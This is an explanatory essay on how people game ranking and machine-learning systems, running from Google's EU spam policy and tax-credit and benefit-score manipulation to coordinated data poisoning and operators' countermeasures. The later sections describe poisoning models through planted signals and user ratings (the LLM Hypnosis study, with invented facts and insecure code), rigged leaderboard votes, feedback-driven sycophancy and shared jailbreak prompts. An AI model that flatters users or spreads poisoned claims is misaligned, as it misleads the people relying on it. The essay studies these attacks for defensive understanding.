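European publishers objected to Google's policy on borrowed reputations because they saw sponsored sections and affiliate reviews as ordinary ways of paying for journalism. The German media company ActMeraki complained in April 2025, and the European Commission opened formal proceedings on 13 November 2025, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments*. EUbusiness reported that the Commission was concerned that the policy appeared to affect a "common and legitimate" way for publishers to make money.

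The case falls under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which requires Google to rank websites on fair and non-discriminatory conditions. Breaches can bring fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Google called the investigation misguided, and its chief scientist for search, Pandu Nayak, described the deals between publishers and advertisers as "a pay-to-play scheme". By May 2026, however, Google was offering to change its spam policy, according to The Star's *Google offers changes to spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine* (2026).

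Google announced the outcome on 28 August in its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026). Since 30 August, penalties under the policy have not affected results for people searching from the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google may instead separate the offending section from the rest of the site, so that over time the section ranks on its own. Publishers are still notified of penalties and can ask for reconsideration, and eligible publishers can then take a dispute to mediation.

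Google calls this an adjustment of its enforcement. A Commission spokesman welcomed it as "the repeal of this policy" and said the Commission would monitor the new version, according to The Express Tribune's *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026). The risk of a fine therefore hasn't gone away. (The €890 million that the Commission fined Google in July 2026 was for other conduct.)

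Critics expect search to get worse. *Google’s Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, argues that low-quality pages will more easily benefit from the rankings of reputable hosts. This depends on how often and how quickly Google separates the sections from their host sites. A casino page on a newspaper's site gains little from the newspaper's reputation if it has to compete with other casino pages on its own merits, so separation is arguably a neater remedy than a penalty. If Google rarely separates the sections, the exploit it closed in Europe in January 2025 has reopened after about 19 months.

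Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* that the same page can now rank differently depending on where the searcher is. Researchers could run identical searches from Paris and New York before and after 30 August to see whether the penalties had been keeping out casino pages or useful coupons.

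## How an exploit is found and how fast it spreads

Content farms did well for about five years before Google's Panda update, and coupon pages ranked on newspaper sites for years before Google penalised them. Each of these periods is an exposure window, the time between an exploit becoming known and the operator closing it. The harm done in that time depends largely on how quickly people learn the exploit, and researchers have rarely measured that speed. Two of the best measurements come from government benefits, where the formula and the records are easier to study than on a private platform.

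### From a lucky find to a paid service

Some exploits are discovered by accident, as with the Uber driver who found that ignoring UberPOOL requests made them stop. Others come from deliberate probing, as when a loan officer kept changing a customer's recorded debts until the application passed. Probing works best when attempts are easy and results come back quickly.

Whether people share an exploit they have found depends on whether they gain from others using it. Drivers who want to trigger surge pricing need others to log off with them, so they have good reason to recruit. A shop owner who has found a way up the rankings loses the advantage once rivals copy it, so they would do better to keep quiet.

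Written guides spread exploits to strangers. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports that a quick Google search suggested more than 50,000 websites and 3,000 YouTube videos contained the phrase "hack your credit score". The search didn't measure how many people saw them, and some of the advice is probably just to pay bills on time. Operators can read the guides too, which makes the exploits easier to notice.

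Eventually people can pay for an exploit without understanding it. A Taobao seller who orders fake sales doesn't need to know how the ranking works, and a borrower can buy a pack of dispute letters without reading the law behind them. Sellers of these services profit from spreading the exploit, even if each new customer makes it less useful to the others. People also use some of the same channels to share prompts that get around chatbots' safeguards.

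### The Bass model

A model of how new products catch on helps to show why the length of the exposure window matters so much. Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, assumed that the timing of a person's first purchase depends on how many others have already bought. Applied to an exploit, the model is

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F).

F is the share of the population that knows the exploit, and dF/dt is how fast that share is growing. The last term, 1 − F, is the share that doesn't know it yet. Every day, each person in that group has a chance p of finding the exploit independently, whether by luck, by probing or from an official announcement, and a chance qF of learning it from somebody who knows. The chance qF starts at zero and grows towards q as the knowledge spreads.

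In a group of 1,000 drivers with p = 0.01 and q = 0.3 a day, about 10 drivers a day find the exploit by themselves at the start. Once 200 know it, each of the other 800 has a 7% chance of learning it that day (0.01 + 0.3 × 0.2), so about 56 do. The rate peaks at around 80 a day, when almost half of the drivers know, and then falls because fewer are left to tell.

If nobody knows the exploit at the start, the share that knows it after t days is

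F(t) = (1 − x) / (1 + (q/p)x), where x = e^(−(p + q)t).

Half the drivers know the exploit after about 11 days. Without imitation (q = 0), this would take 69 days. The table shows how far the exploit has spread by the time the operator fixes it, and how many times drivers have used it, assuming everyone who knows it uses it once a day.

| Operator fixes it after | Drivers who know | Drivers who would know without imitation | Total uses by 1,000 drivers |
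|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 20% | 7% | about 510 |
| 14 days | 71% | 13% | about 3,650 |
| 30 days | more than 99% | 26% | about 18,600 |

Waiting 30 days instead of 7 is about four times as long but allows 36 times as much use of the exploit. Secrecy helps less than one might expect, because a few finders are enough to start the imitation. If the operator made independent discovery ten times rarer, half the drivers would still know the exploit after 19 days. If the operator halved the imitation rate, q, half would know it after about 18 days.

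These values of p and q are illustrative, and nobody appears to have measured them for a real exploit. *Diffusion of New Products* describes the Bass pattern as recurring across many products and countries, but the use of an exploit is harder to measure than shop sales because people who game an algorithm try not to leave a record. The model also assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, that nobody keeps the exploit secret, and that the reward for using it never changes. Evidence from the two benefit programmes casts doubt on some of these assumptions.

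### Learning a tax credit from the neighbours

The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) tops up the earnings of low-income American families, and its formula is public. It pays a parent with two children 40 cents for each dollar earned, up to a maximum of $5,036 (in 2010 dollars) at earnings of about $12,590. The credit stays at the maximum over a short range of earnings, then shrinks as earnings rise further. A self-employed hairdresser with two children who actually earns $9,000 is due $3,600, but could get another $1,436, less some extra payroll tax, by reporting $12,590. Employees have much less room to misreport their earnings because their employers also report their wages to the tax authority.

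Chetty, Friedman and Saez (2012), in *Using Differences in Knowledge Across Neighborhoods*, used tax records from 1996 to 2009 to see where people had learned about this point. For each area, they calculated the share of claimants who had self-employment income and reported total earnings within $500 of the point. Many of these reports were false. In a sample of audited returns, the cluster at the point shrank to a third of its size once auditors corrected the figures.

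The formula was public, but many people didn't know it. Chetty and colleagues cite interviews with 42 families. About 90% had heard of the credit, but only two families knew that they had to earn a certain amount to get the most from it. In 1996 the clustering was common in only a few places, such as southern Texas, New York City and Miami. By 2009 it had spread across much of the country, and the national share had almost tripled. That is growth of roughly 8% a year, which is very slow compared with the invented drivers.

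People who moved house learned much faster. Among those who moved from an area with middling clustering to one with the highest, the share reporting the ideal income rose by 1.9 percentage points in the first year, which was 53% of the gap between the two kinds of area. Average refunds rose by about $60 for each extra percentage point of clustering when people moved somewhere with more of it, but didn't change significantly when they moved somewhere with less.

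This asymmetry is the best evidence that people were learning. If the areas differed only in how strictly officials enforced the rules or how honest people felt they ought to be, those who left a high-clustering area should also have changed their behaviour. Instead, they seem to have kept what they had learned. Differences in tax compliance between states also explained less than 1% of the variation, although the audits behind that figure weren't designed to compare states.

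The number of EITC claimants per square mile explained about 60% of the variation between areas. Clustering was similar in dense and sparse areas in 1996, but then grew much faster in the dense ones. Clustering was also more common where more people used paid tax preparers, even among residents who didn't use one. Preparers may have told their clients, who told their neighbours, or preparation firms may have opened where refunds were already large.

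So knowledge could spread quickly within a neighbourhood and still take more than a decade to reach the rest of the country. A single q for the whole population would not capture this, because someone in Rapid City, South Dakota, where only 0.6% of claimants reported the ideal income, had few neighbours to learn from. Tax returns are also annual, so even a well-informed person could act only once a year.

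The measurement counts only the people who acted on what they knew, so it would miss an honest hairdresser who understood the formula perfectly.

### A formula sent to Colombian officials

In Colombia, the government itself distributed the formula for its poverty score. From 1994, municipal officials interviewed poor households for a survey called the Census of the Poor. A computer program turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100, and urban families scoring 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. Sometime after July 1997, the central government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation, which it also distributed as a pamphlet.

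Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the scores of about 18 million people. Without interference, about as many people should have scored just below the cut-off of 47 as just above it. This was roughly true at first, but in 1998 a sharp drop in the number of people appeared exactly at the cut-off, and it grew until the survey ended in 2003.

Officials had used the programme for political ends before they knew the formula. Many residents thought that an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews jumped before the 1997 mayoral elections. After the pamphlet, officials could give voters a qualifying score instead of just an interview. On a single day, one municipality recorded the same score of 31 for about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods. Their records had identical answers about schooling, earnings and possessions,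 and listed the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk. Copying answers that work, like buying a template letter, takes little understanding of the system.

Camacho and Conover found around 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% scored below the cut-off, compared with only half of respondents in a 1993 national household survey. They roughly estimate that three million people nationwide had their scores changed, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified.

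A recession in 1999 wouldn't explain a drop at exactly 47, though it could have made more people poor. Camacho and Conover also found no such drop when they applied the formula to separate household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, whose respondents had nothing to gain from a low score. The timing is therefore strong evidence that the pamphlet was responsible, although the researchers couldn't compare officials who received it with similar officials who didn't.

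Björkegren and colleagues did make that kind of comparison, in an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. An app on their phones guessed things about them, such as whether they had a high income, and paid them if the guess was the one they wanted. The researchers randomly varied how much people knew about the app's rule for guessing. Disclosing the rule made the predictions of standard models 23% less accurate on average. Unlike the Colombian officials, these participants had the rule explained to them as part of a paid task, so the experiment shows how people use information they are given but not how they would come across it.

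In the Bass model, the pamphlet was a large, sudden increase in p, because officials all over the country could learn the formula without hearing it from one another. The cheating still took years to peak, perhaps partly because officials knew how to cheat before they had enough to gain from it. The drop at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were more closely contested, but only in the six months before an election, a pattern that the spread of knowledge alone can't explain.

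In 2003, about six years after the pamphlet, Colombia began a second version of the survey with new questions and a secret formula. Camacho and Conover cite a 2008 study that found individuals manipulating the second version too.

### The public against OpenAI's game bots

In the late 2010s, OpenAI let the public look for weaknesses in bots it had trained to play Dota 2, an online battle game. These bots are very different from today's AI models, but the matches are still useful because so many people were openly trying to beat the same system.

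In August 2017, players at a tournament tried to beat a bot that played Dota 2 one-on-one, using any means they could. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that they played over 1,000 games and found three kinds of exploit. In the first, a player lured the game's computer-controlled soldiers into a long chase around the map until the bot's defensive tower fell. Other players could copy this fairly easily. In the second, players bought items that made them faster than the bot at the start. The third required such precise attacks that it was mainly useful to very good players.

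The later system, OpenAI Five, played in teams of five and beat the world champions on 13 April 2019. From 18 to 21 April, anyone could play against it online. OpenAI's paper *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games, and that 29 of them won a total of 42. The bot's reported win rate of 99.4% includes 3,140 games that people abandoned, often because they were losing. It won 99.0% of the games played to the end.

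The first human win against OpenAI's Dota 2 bot came after six hours and nine minutes and 459 games, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. Players pooled what they learned about the bot's weaknesses, and hundreds of thousands of people watched matches online. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* notes that OpenAI had also switched off the bot's learning. A strategy that worked once could therefore work again, and teams did repeat their most successful ones.

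Even so, the winning strategies didn't spread far. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team had 10 of the 42 human wins. The other 32 were divided among 28 teams, so most of the winning teams won only once. Only three teams beat the bot in the first 1,000 games. If each won once in those games, the human win rate roughly doubled afterwards, from 0.3% to 0.6%, but three early wins are too few to rule out chance.

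OpenAI's chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, concluded that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works on ordinary game bots. The results fit his conclusion, although the test lasted only four days and the game had restricted rules. Most of the players who won were among the best in the world, so an average team may not have been able to copy their methods even after learning what they were.

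### Why the times can't be compared

The table lists times from these cases and earlier ones. A discovery clock measures how long people take to find something that works, and a spread clock measures how quickly others adopt it. An effect clock runs from an action, or from the information that makes it possible, to a visible result. A fix clock runs until the operator removes the exploit or its results.

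| Case | Clock | What happened | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | Discovery | From the opening of the public matches to the first human win | 6 hours 9 minutes |
| EITC, people who moved | Spread | Movers closed 53% of the gap with their new area | Within a year |
| EITC, whole country | Spread | The share reporting the ideal income almost tripled | 13 years |
| Reagan National Airport | Effect | Drivers switched off their apps and the fare rose | Minutes |
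| Taobao | Effect | Shops bought reputation points and their scores jumped | Within a day |
| Colombia's poverty score | Effect | Officials received the formula and a drop appeared at 47 | By the following year |
| Fake Amazon reviews | Fix | Amazon deleted the reviews it caught | Median of 53 days |
| Content farms | Fix | Google released the Panda update | About 5 years |
| Colombia's poverty score | Fix | The government replaced the formula | About 6 years |

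The times in the table can measure different things, so they don't show that people beat game bots faster than they learn about tax credits. The six hours ended with one success by one team, while the 13 years cover a change in the behaviour of a whole country. Even times from the same kind of clock can differ in this way. Amazon's 53 days is the time taken to delete a single review, after which the seller can buy another, but Colombia's six years ended with a new formula for everybody. The time an AI answer engine takes to cite a new page would be an effect clock, and it wouldn't show how many people had learned to write such pages.

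Measuring in calendar time also leaves out how many attempts people made. Teams played 459 games against OpenAI Five in six hours because many could play at once. A taxpayer who files once a year gets 13 attempts in 13 years, so learning to game the tax credit looks less slow when measured in attempts.

The table also leaves out failed exploits. A driver whose trick doesn't work has little reason to post about it, and a company that closes a loophole within an hour seldom announces it. Researchers tend to study exploits that have already had a large effect on the data, not ones that never spread beyond a few friends. The table's fix times are therefore probably longer than is typical, and its spread times shorter. Exploits that people have kept secret are missing too, and some of those may have lasted longer than anything in the table. The OpenAI Five results do include failures, because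 OpenAI counted every game, including the thousands in which people tried something and lost.

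## How many coordinated users it takes to change what a model learns

OpenAI had switched off its Dota 2 bot's learning before the public matches, so players could exploit its weaknesses but couldn't give it new ones. They were trying to fool a model that had finished learning, much like borrowers who pay off a card early to raise their credit score, or the drivers in the #DeclineNow campaign who tried to raise DoorDash's pay offers.

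Many operators also retrain their models on recent data from users. People who alter that data can change the model's decisions about everyone. One person among millions usually has almost no influence on what a model learns, so changing those decisions tends to take a group.

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, worked out how large the group has to be. In algorithmic collective action, a fraction α of users change their own data by an agreed rule, and the firm trains its model on the mixture

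P = αP* + (1 − α)P₀,

where P₀ is the ordinary data and P* is the group's altered data. The group wants the model to link a signal, such as an unusual symbol in a résumé, to an outcome it has chosen, such as the label "software developer". Its success, S(α), is the chance that the trained model gives this outcome to a random input once somebody adds the signal.

### Why a rare signal needs so few people

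If members can change both their data and the label attached to it, Hardt and colleagues prove that

S(α) ≥ 1 − [(1 − α)/α] × [((1 − ε)Δ + ε)/(1 − 2ε)] × ξ.

Here ξ is the share of ordinary data that already carries the signal. Δ measures how strongly that ordinary data points to some other outcome, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). ε is how far the model falls short of the best possible one for its training data, from 0 for a perfect fit to just under 0.5.

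Suppose a freelancing site has 100,000 résumés, the model fits them perfectly, and Δ is 1, the worst case for the group. The group's failure rate is then at most the number of outsiders who carry the signal divided by the number of members. If ten outsiders carry the signal, 100 members are enough for a success rate of at least 90%.

| Ordinary résumés that already contain the symbol | Members enough for 90% success |
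|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 1% | about 9,100 |
| 10% | 50,000 |

A model can learn what a symbol means only from the résumés that contain it. If the symbol is rare, the group supplies nearly all of those résumés, and the other 99,000 or so hardly affect what the model learns about it. The formula gives a group size that guarantees success, so smaller groups may succeed as well.

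It also implies that better models are easier to steer. A poorly fitted model may miss a rare pattern, so if ε were 0.25 in this example, the group would need about twice as many members in the top row. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) derives tighter bounds and concludes that larger platforms may be more vulnerable.

### Marked résumés

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory by training a small language model more than 2,000 times to predict up to ten IT skills from résumés on a freelancing platform. No freelancers took part; the researchers edited some of the 25,000 training résumés themselves, inserting a rarely used dash every 20 words, and put the same dash in 4,783 test résumés.

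When coordinated users added a dash to the text of their résumés and also changed the labels, the model almost always gave their chosen label to test résumés with the dash. They needed to change well under 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés.

Changing only the text was harder. In this version, the researchers added the dash only to résumés that already had the chosen label. They needed to change about 10% of the résumés with that label, or roughly 250 for database administrators, 500 for web developers and 1,250 for software developers. Even then, the dash reliably got the chosen skill onto the model's list but not to the top of it. The rest of the text apparently outweighed the dash, because the dash got the skill to the top much more often once the researchers had scrambled some of the labels.

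The spacing of the dashes hardly mattered. Longer training made smaller groups effective, as the theory predicts. Which version is more realistic depends on who supplies the labels. Freelancers who choose their own skill tags control both the text and the label, but if the platform's staff assign the tags, freelancers can use only the text version.

### Promoting a song through playlists

In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) studied whether fans could get a new song recommended to strangers by adding it to their own playlists. They took a model that the streaming service Deezer had deployed and trained it on 980,000 playlists made by Spotify users. Each simulated fan added the song to one playlist and changed nothing else.

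Where the fans put the song made most of the difference. The model learns which songs tend to follow which, and recommends only the few most likely to come next. A new song placed after a hit competes with many others, but after an obscure track, a single placement can be enough to get it recommended. Almost half of the tracks in the data appear only once. Small groups therefore did best by placing the song straight after the least popular track in each playlist. Larger groups did better by all placing it just before popular songs, where their combined placements were enough to compete.

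With about 250 playlists, or 0.025% of the total, the song's share of recommendations was up to 25 times its share of the training playlists. That was 40 times as many recommendations as an average song with the same number of appearances received. Putting the song in the same position in every playlist had almost no effect, and placing it at random had no effect for the smallest groups.

With a gain of 25, the model recommended the song for only about 0.6% of playlists (25 × 0.025%), or roughly one in 160. This could still matter a lot to an unknown musician. Fans would also need to know which tracks are obscure. Using play counts from Spotify's website as a guide, a group with 1% of the playlists kept over 85% of the gain it would have had with perfect information.

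Other listeners lost little. Even when the group controlled more than 3% of playlists, fewer than 15% of the song's recommendations displaced a song that suited the listener. The displaced songs came from artists of all levels of popularity, and the fans' own recommendations stayed as accurate as before. But these results cover only one campaign at a time. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that famous artists, or one person with many playlists, could use the same method. If every artist's fans used it, much of the gain would presumably cancel out.

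### Fans who move the charts

Real fans organise on a far larger scale, though mostly to influence rankings based on activity counts. For *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2024), Xiao, Zheng and colleagues spent two years observing 43 organisers from 12 Chinese fan clubs, who together could mobilise millions of people. The organisers developed theories about how each platform ranked content, tested them and issued instructions, which ordinary fans carried out without any say in the strategy.

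Two platforms changed their rankings in response to campaigns like these. In December 2020, the Chinese social network Weibo gave entertainment its own trending list after fans repeatedly pushed celebrities up the main one. In 2023, Melon, South Korea's leading music streaming service, stopped counting muted plays, which fans had used to lift their idols' songs. By one estimate, these muted plays generated $33.2 million in revenue in 2022.

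The platforms probably wouldn't have acted if the fans had failed to move the rankings. But the fans' success is weak evidence for the theory about small groups, because a chart based on play counts has no rare signal to exploit. Each muted play competes with all the genuine plays of other songs, so fans need enormous numbers.

### Mistakes and rival groups

Large groups find it harder to get everyone to follow instructions. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) repeated the résumé experiment with simulated members who made mistakes, such as inserting the wrong character. When the group supplied 0.5% of the résumés, success fell from nearly 100% to below 60% if many members got both the character and the label wrong. If they got only the character wrong, the group did almost as well as one without mistakes.

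In one comparison, a group with 0.25% of the résumés and a 10% error rate did better than a group twice as large with a 40% error rate. On 20,000 training résumés, the smaller group would have 45 correct members and 5 mistaken ones, and the larger would have 60 correct and 40 mistaken. The larger group did worse despite having more correct members, so the mistakes must have done harm. An organiser in that position would do better to explain the instructions again than to recruit more people.

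A second group with its own aims can do similar damage. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) gave each of two groups a character to insert and a job label to aim for. When both groups used the same character for different jobs, both did much worse. In one case they interfered with each other even when they used different characters, perhaps because the model treated the two characters as similar.

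Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, extend the bound to cover this. For a perfectly fitted model, rivals add at most this much to a group's failure rate:

overlap × (members of groups with other aims ÷ members of this group),

where the overlap is the largest share of any group's altered data that carries another group's signal. Take two groups of 100 that want different labels. If the overlap is 20%, each group's guaranteed success drops by 20 percentage points. If they use exactly the same signal, neither has any guarantee left. If they want the same label, the penalty disappears whatever the overlap.

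A group can also benefit directly from another group's data if that data links the same signal to the same outcome (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026, *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*). Groups don't have to share their plans to calculate a guarantee, because each can assume the worst about the others. The guarantees held for models trained on altered US Census data.

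### One user's ratings and everybody's chatbot

Chatbot users supply labels whenever they click thumbs up or thumbs down. *Constraining Participation* (2024) reports that 76% of 526 surveyed ChatGPT users had done so. Companies use some of these ratings to train later versions of their models. They have generally seen little risk in this, partly because any one person's ratings are a tiny share of the total.

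Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) show in *LLM Hypnosis* that a single user can sometimes change what a model learns. They simulated a user with no special access, who could only write prompts and rate the answers. A few hundred ratings were enough to make a small language model repeat invented facts to other people, in conversations quite unlike the ones the user had rated. The method also worked for fake financial news and insecure code. The model's general abilities barely changed, so an operator's routine tests might not have revealed the problem.

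The main experiments used models with seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the malicious ratings made up 10% of only 2,000 training examples. Nobody could supply a tenth of the ratings for a major chatbot. Hillel and colleagues reply that, in other research on corrupted training data, the number of bad examples mattered more than their share. The bound for résumés suggests why this could be true for some claims and not others. An invented animal appears nowhere else in the data, so nothing contradicts a few hundred ratings about it, whereas a false claim about a famous company would have to outweigh a lot of accurate text. The experiments don't show whether this holds for a large commercial model.

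Users' ratings can also change a model without any planning. Hillel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 disclosures about sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its users, to illustrate a risk of learning from feedback. People who prefer agreeable answers could together make a model more sycophantic without coordinating.

A small number of votes can also change public rankings of language models. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) cites a finding that a few hundred rigged votes out of 1.7 million could significantly change the top rankings. It also shows that removing 0.003% of the votes can change the rankings. These votes affect a model's reputation, but they affect what it learns only if a developer trains on them.

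### Filters, free riders and models that don't retrain

The signals that work best in theory may be the easiest to remove. An operator that strips unusual characters from résumés before training would remove the dash without knowing anyone had planted it. A song added to a playlist is harder to filter out, because users normally add songs to playlists. Operators can also train with differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit how much any single record affects the model. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) studies collective action under this kind of training, which can make it harder for a group to succeed.

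Members may also leave the work to others. Hardt and colleagues suppose that joining costs c and that outsiders get a fraction γ of the benefit. Joining then pays only if

S(α) > c/(1 − γ).

If the burden of joining equals 5% of the value of full success and outsiders get half the benefit, joining is worthwhile once the success rate passes 10%. If outsiders get 95% of the benefit, the success rate would have to exceed 100%, so joining is never worthwhile. The résumé scheme looks much more like the second case, since anyone who hears about the dash can use it later without helping to plant it. In the text-only version, the people who plant the dash already have the label, so they gain the least. This is less of a problem for fans because many enjoy promoting their idols, which makes joining little burden or even a benefit in itself.

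The most basic assumption is that the operator will train on the altered data. Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager (2026), in *Test-Time Collective Action*, point out that users rarely control whether it does. They cite earlier work showing that an operator can use data from before a campaign began, or hold the altered data until it has a model that resists the manipulation. They therefore propose that groups act together on a finished model instead.

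Some systems learn from a user without changing the answers other users get. *UPSHIFT* (2026) describes a method that turns one person's past feedback into an adjustment and applies it only when answering that person. The shared model stays frozen, so a thousand people who coordinated their feedback would change only the answers they receive.

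## What an operator can do in response

Freezing a model, as OpenAI did with its Dota 2 bot, leaves known exploits working. Retraining can close them, but it gives people a new rule to game. An operator can also rely less on data that people can alter, keep the rule secret, or make gaming harder.

### How people respond to a published rule

Strategic classification is the standard model of this contest. In the version by Hardt and colleagues, the operator publishes a rule, and each person then gives a best response, changing their data in the way that leaves them best off after subtracting the cost of the change. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so someone facing rejection will change their data to gain acceptance if the cost is at most 2. Someone the rule already accepts changes nothing.

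An operator that knows these costs can account for them when it sets the bar for approval. Suppose borrowers with a score of 50 or more deserve loans, and every borrower can afford to add up to 10 points. If the operator sets the bar at 60, all the deserving borrowers can reach it and the others can't. Every decision is then correct, but borrowers who start between 50 and 60 have to spend money to get loans they already deserved.

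Hardt and colleagues prove that an algorithm can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule when the costs of gaming follow a fairly simple pattern, but that finding one can be computationally intractable for general costs. They tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. The method beat a standard classifier even when the simulated spammers gamed only a little, and when the estimate of their costs was somewhat wrong.

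Many rules produce a score instead of a yes or no. Suppose a rule adds w points for each unit of some behaviour, each point is worth a dollar, and changing the behaviour by s units costs a person cs²/2 dollars. Small changes are then cheap, and larger ones get steadily more expensive. The best response is the s that maximises ws − cs²/2, which is

s = w/c,

the rule's weight divided by the manipulation cost.

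Suppose a phone-app lender adds two points for every call a borrower makes in a week. Grace normally makes 50 calls and Peter 46. If c is 0.5 for both, each makes four extra calls, so the lender sees 54 and 50. Grace is still four calls ahead, and the lender can recover the original scores by subtracting eight points from everybody. The only loss is the $4 of effort each borrower wastes.

Now suppose Peter finds gaming easier, with a c of 0.2. He makes ten extra calls, reaches 56 and overtakes Grace. The lender can't correct for the extra calls because it doesn't know how many each person made. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) call such data "muddled" because it mixes the quality the operator wants to measure with the ability to game. The difference in gaming ability in this example is realistic. In the Kenyan phone experiment by Björkegren and colleagues,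 people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times easier to change their phone use than people at the 10th, the same ratio as between Peter and Grace.

Unequal ability to game the system can occasionally help the operator. If gaming were easier for Grace instead, it would widen her lead from four calls to ten and make the two easier to tell apart.

### When retraining settles down

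Once the lender refits its model, Grace and Peter have a new rule to respond to. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when this back-and-forth comes to rest. Retraining converges on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the most that the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. γ measures how sharply the model's error rises as it moves away from its best fit, and β limits how abruptly the slope of that error can change. People's response to a change in the model must be weak compared with how sharply the error rises. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance by a factor of at least 1,000.

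In the paper's credit-scoring example, applicants shift each feature by ε times its weight, so ε is 1/c, where c measures how hard features are to change. The easier a model is to game, the less an operator can count on retraining to settle on a stable model.

When the condition fails, retraining may never settle. For example, a map app might predict the probability that a road will be jammed. If it predicts 0.5 or more, drivers avoid the road and it stays clear. If it predicts less, they all take the road and jam it. If the app retrains each day on the previous day's traffic, its predictions will alternate between 1 and 0 and be wrong every day.

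Retraining on all the past days works better in this case, because the average moves towards 0.5. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves a similar result in general. A single stable model may not exist or may be intractable to find, but an operator can choose at random among the successive models that a suitable learning method produces. However people respond, this mixture is nearly stable, in the sense that no single model would have done much better on the data the mixture generates. The guarantee is modest, since a map app that always predicts 0.5 is stable but not much use to a driver.

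Björkegren and colleagues simulated how badly a rule can perform in the rounds before convergence. In the simulation, the rule used three behaviours, and the most informative was also the easiest to change. People who scored high on that behaviour were ten times as good at gaming the rule as the rest.

| Rule | Squared error if nobody games | Squared error once people respond |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | 0.27 | 3,961 |
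| Retrained once | 3.3 | 626 |
| Retrained twice | 12.9 | 8.4 |
| Retrained three times | 9.3 | 4.4 |
| Retrained 100 times | 8.4 | 2.1 |
| Retrained 1,000 times | 9.2 | 1.96 |
| Rule that anticipates gaming | 9.2 | 1.94 |

The retrained rules used data from all earlier rounds. Retraining on only the latest round made the rule alternate between high and low weights on the easy behaviour, much like the map app. The rule that anticipates gaming cut that weight from about 3.0 to 0.5 at the start. If nobody gamed, its error would be 9.2 instead of 0.27.

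The researchers chose this example to show how standard methods can fail, so 3,961 isn't a typical figure. Operators can learn more from what happened when the researchers assumed that gaming cost twice as much as it really did and ignored links between the behaviours. The error was then 10.8, so even a rough guess about costs avoided nearly all of the damage. Two rounds of retraining reduced the error to 2.5.

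### Reacting too fast

An operator can retrain more often, but this also changes who is responding to whom, because the side that adapts faster ends up following the slower one. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) compares a spam filter that stays in place for months with one that retrains every few hours. Spammers facing the slow filter write whatever gets past it. If they change their emails only once a week, the fast filter will adapt long before their next change, so they do better to send emails that will cause it to retrain in their favor.

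Drivers who switch off their apps to raise a fare exploit how quickly the pricing formula responds. In the surge formula that Schröder and colleagues simulated, 30 of 45 waiting drivers could raise the fee from $5 to $15 by going offline. If the formula used the average number waiting over the past half hour, a two-minute switch-off would lower the count only from 45 to 43, and the fee would rise to about $5.67. The drivers would have to give up half an hour of work to get the full increase. But fares would also respond more slowly to a real shortage.

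An operator can sometimes do better by letting users lead and adjusting its model in response. Zrnic and colleagues prove that with logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no predictions, both sides can prefer this outcome. A plausible reason is that users gain little from inflating their data if the model will promptly adjust for it, so they waste less effort. But the theory treats all users as one player, which fits drivers acting together better than borrowers, who each have too little influence on the model to lead.

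### Giving manipulable data less weight

Even when retraining settles, it can settle on the wrong rule. Frankel and Kartik show this with a rule that estimates people's quality by multiplying one manipulable measurement by a weight w. In the simplest case, where gaming ability has nothing to do with quality and quality has a variance of 1, the average squared error works out as

(1 − w)² + kw⁴.

The first term is the loss from using the data too little. The second is the damage from gaming, which grows quickly as the weight increases. The number k is larger when the data are easier to manipulate and when people differ more in how well they can manipulate them. If everybody games equally well, k is zero and the operator should use the full weight of 1.

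With k at 0.875, an operator that starts at 1 and keeps retraining on the latest data moves to 0.53, then 0.80, 0.64 and 0.74, and eventually settles at 0.7. These figures closely match Frankel and Kartik's illustration.

| What the operator does | Weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the data | 0 | 1.00 |
| Assumes that nobody games | 1 | 0.88 |
| Retrains until the weight stops changing | 0.7 | 0.30 |
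| Commits to a lower weight | 0.6 | 0.27 |

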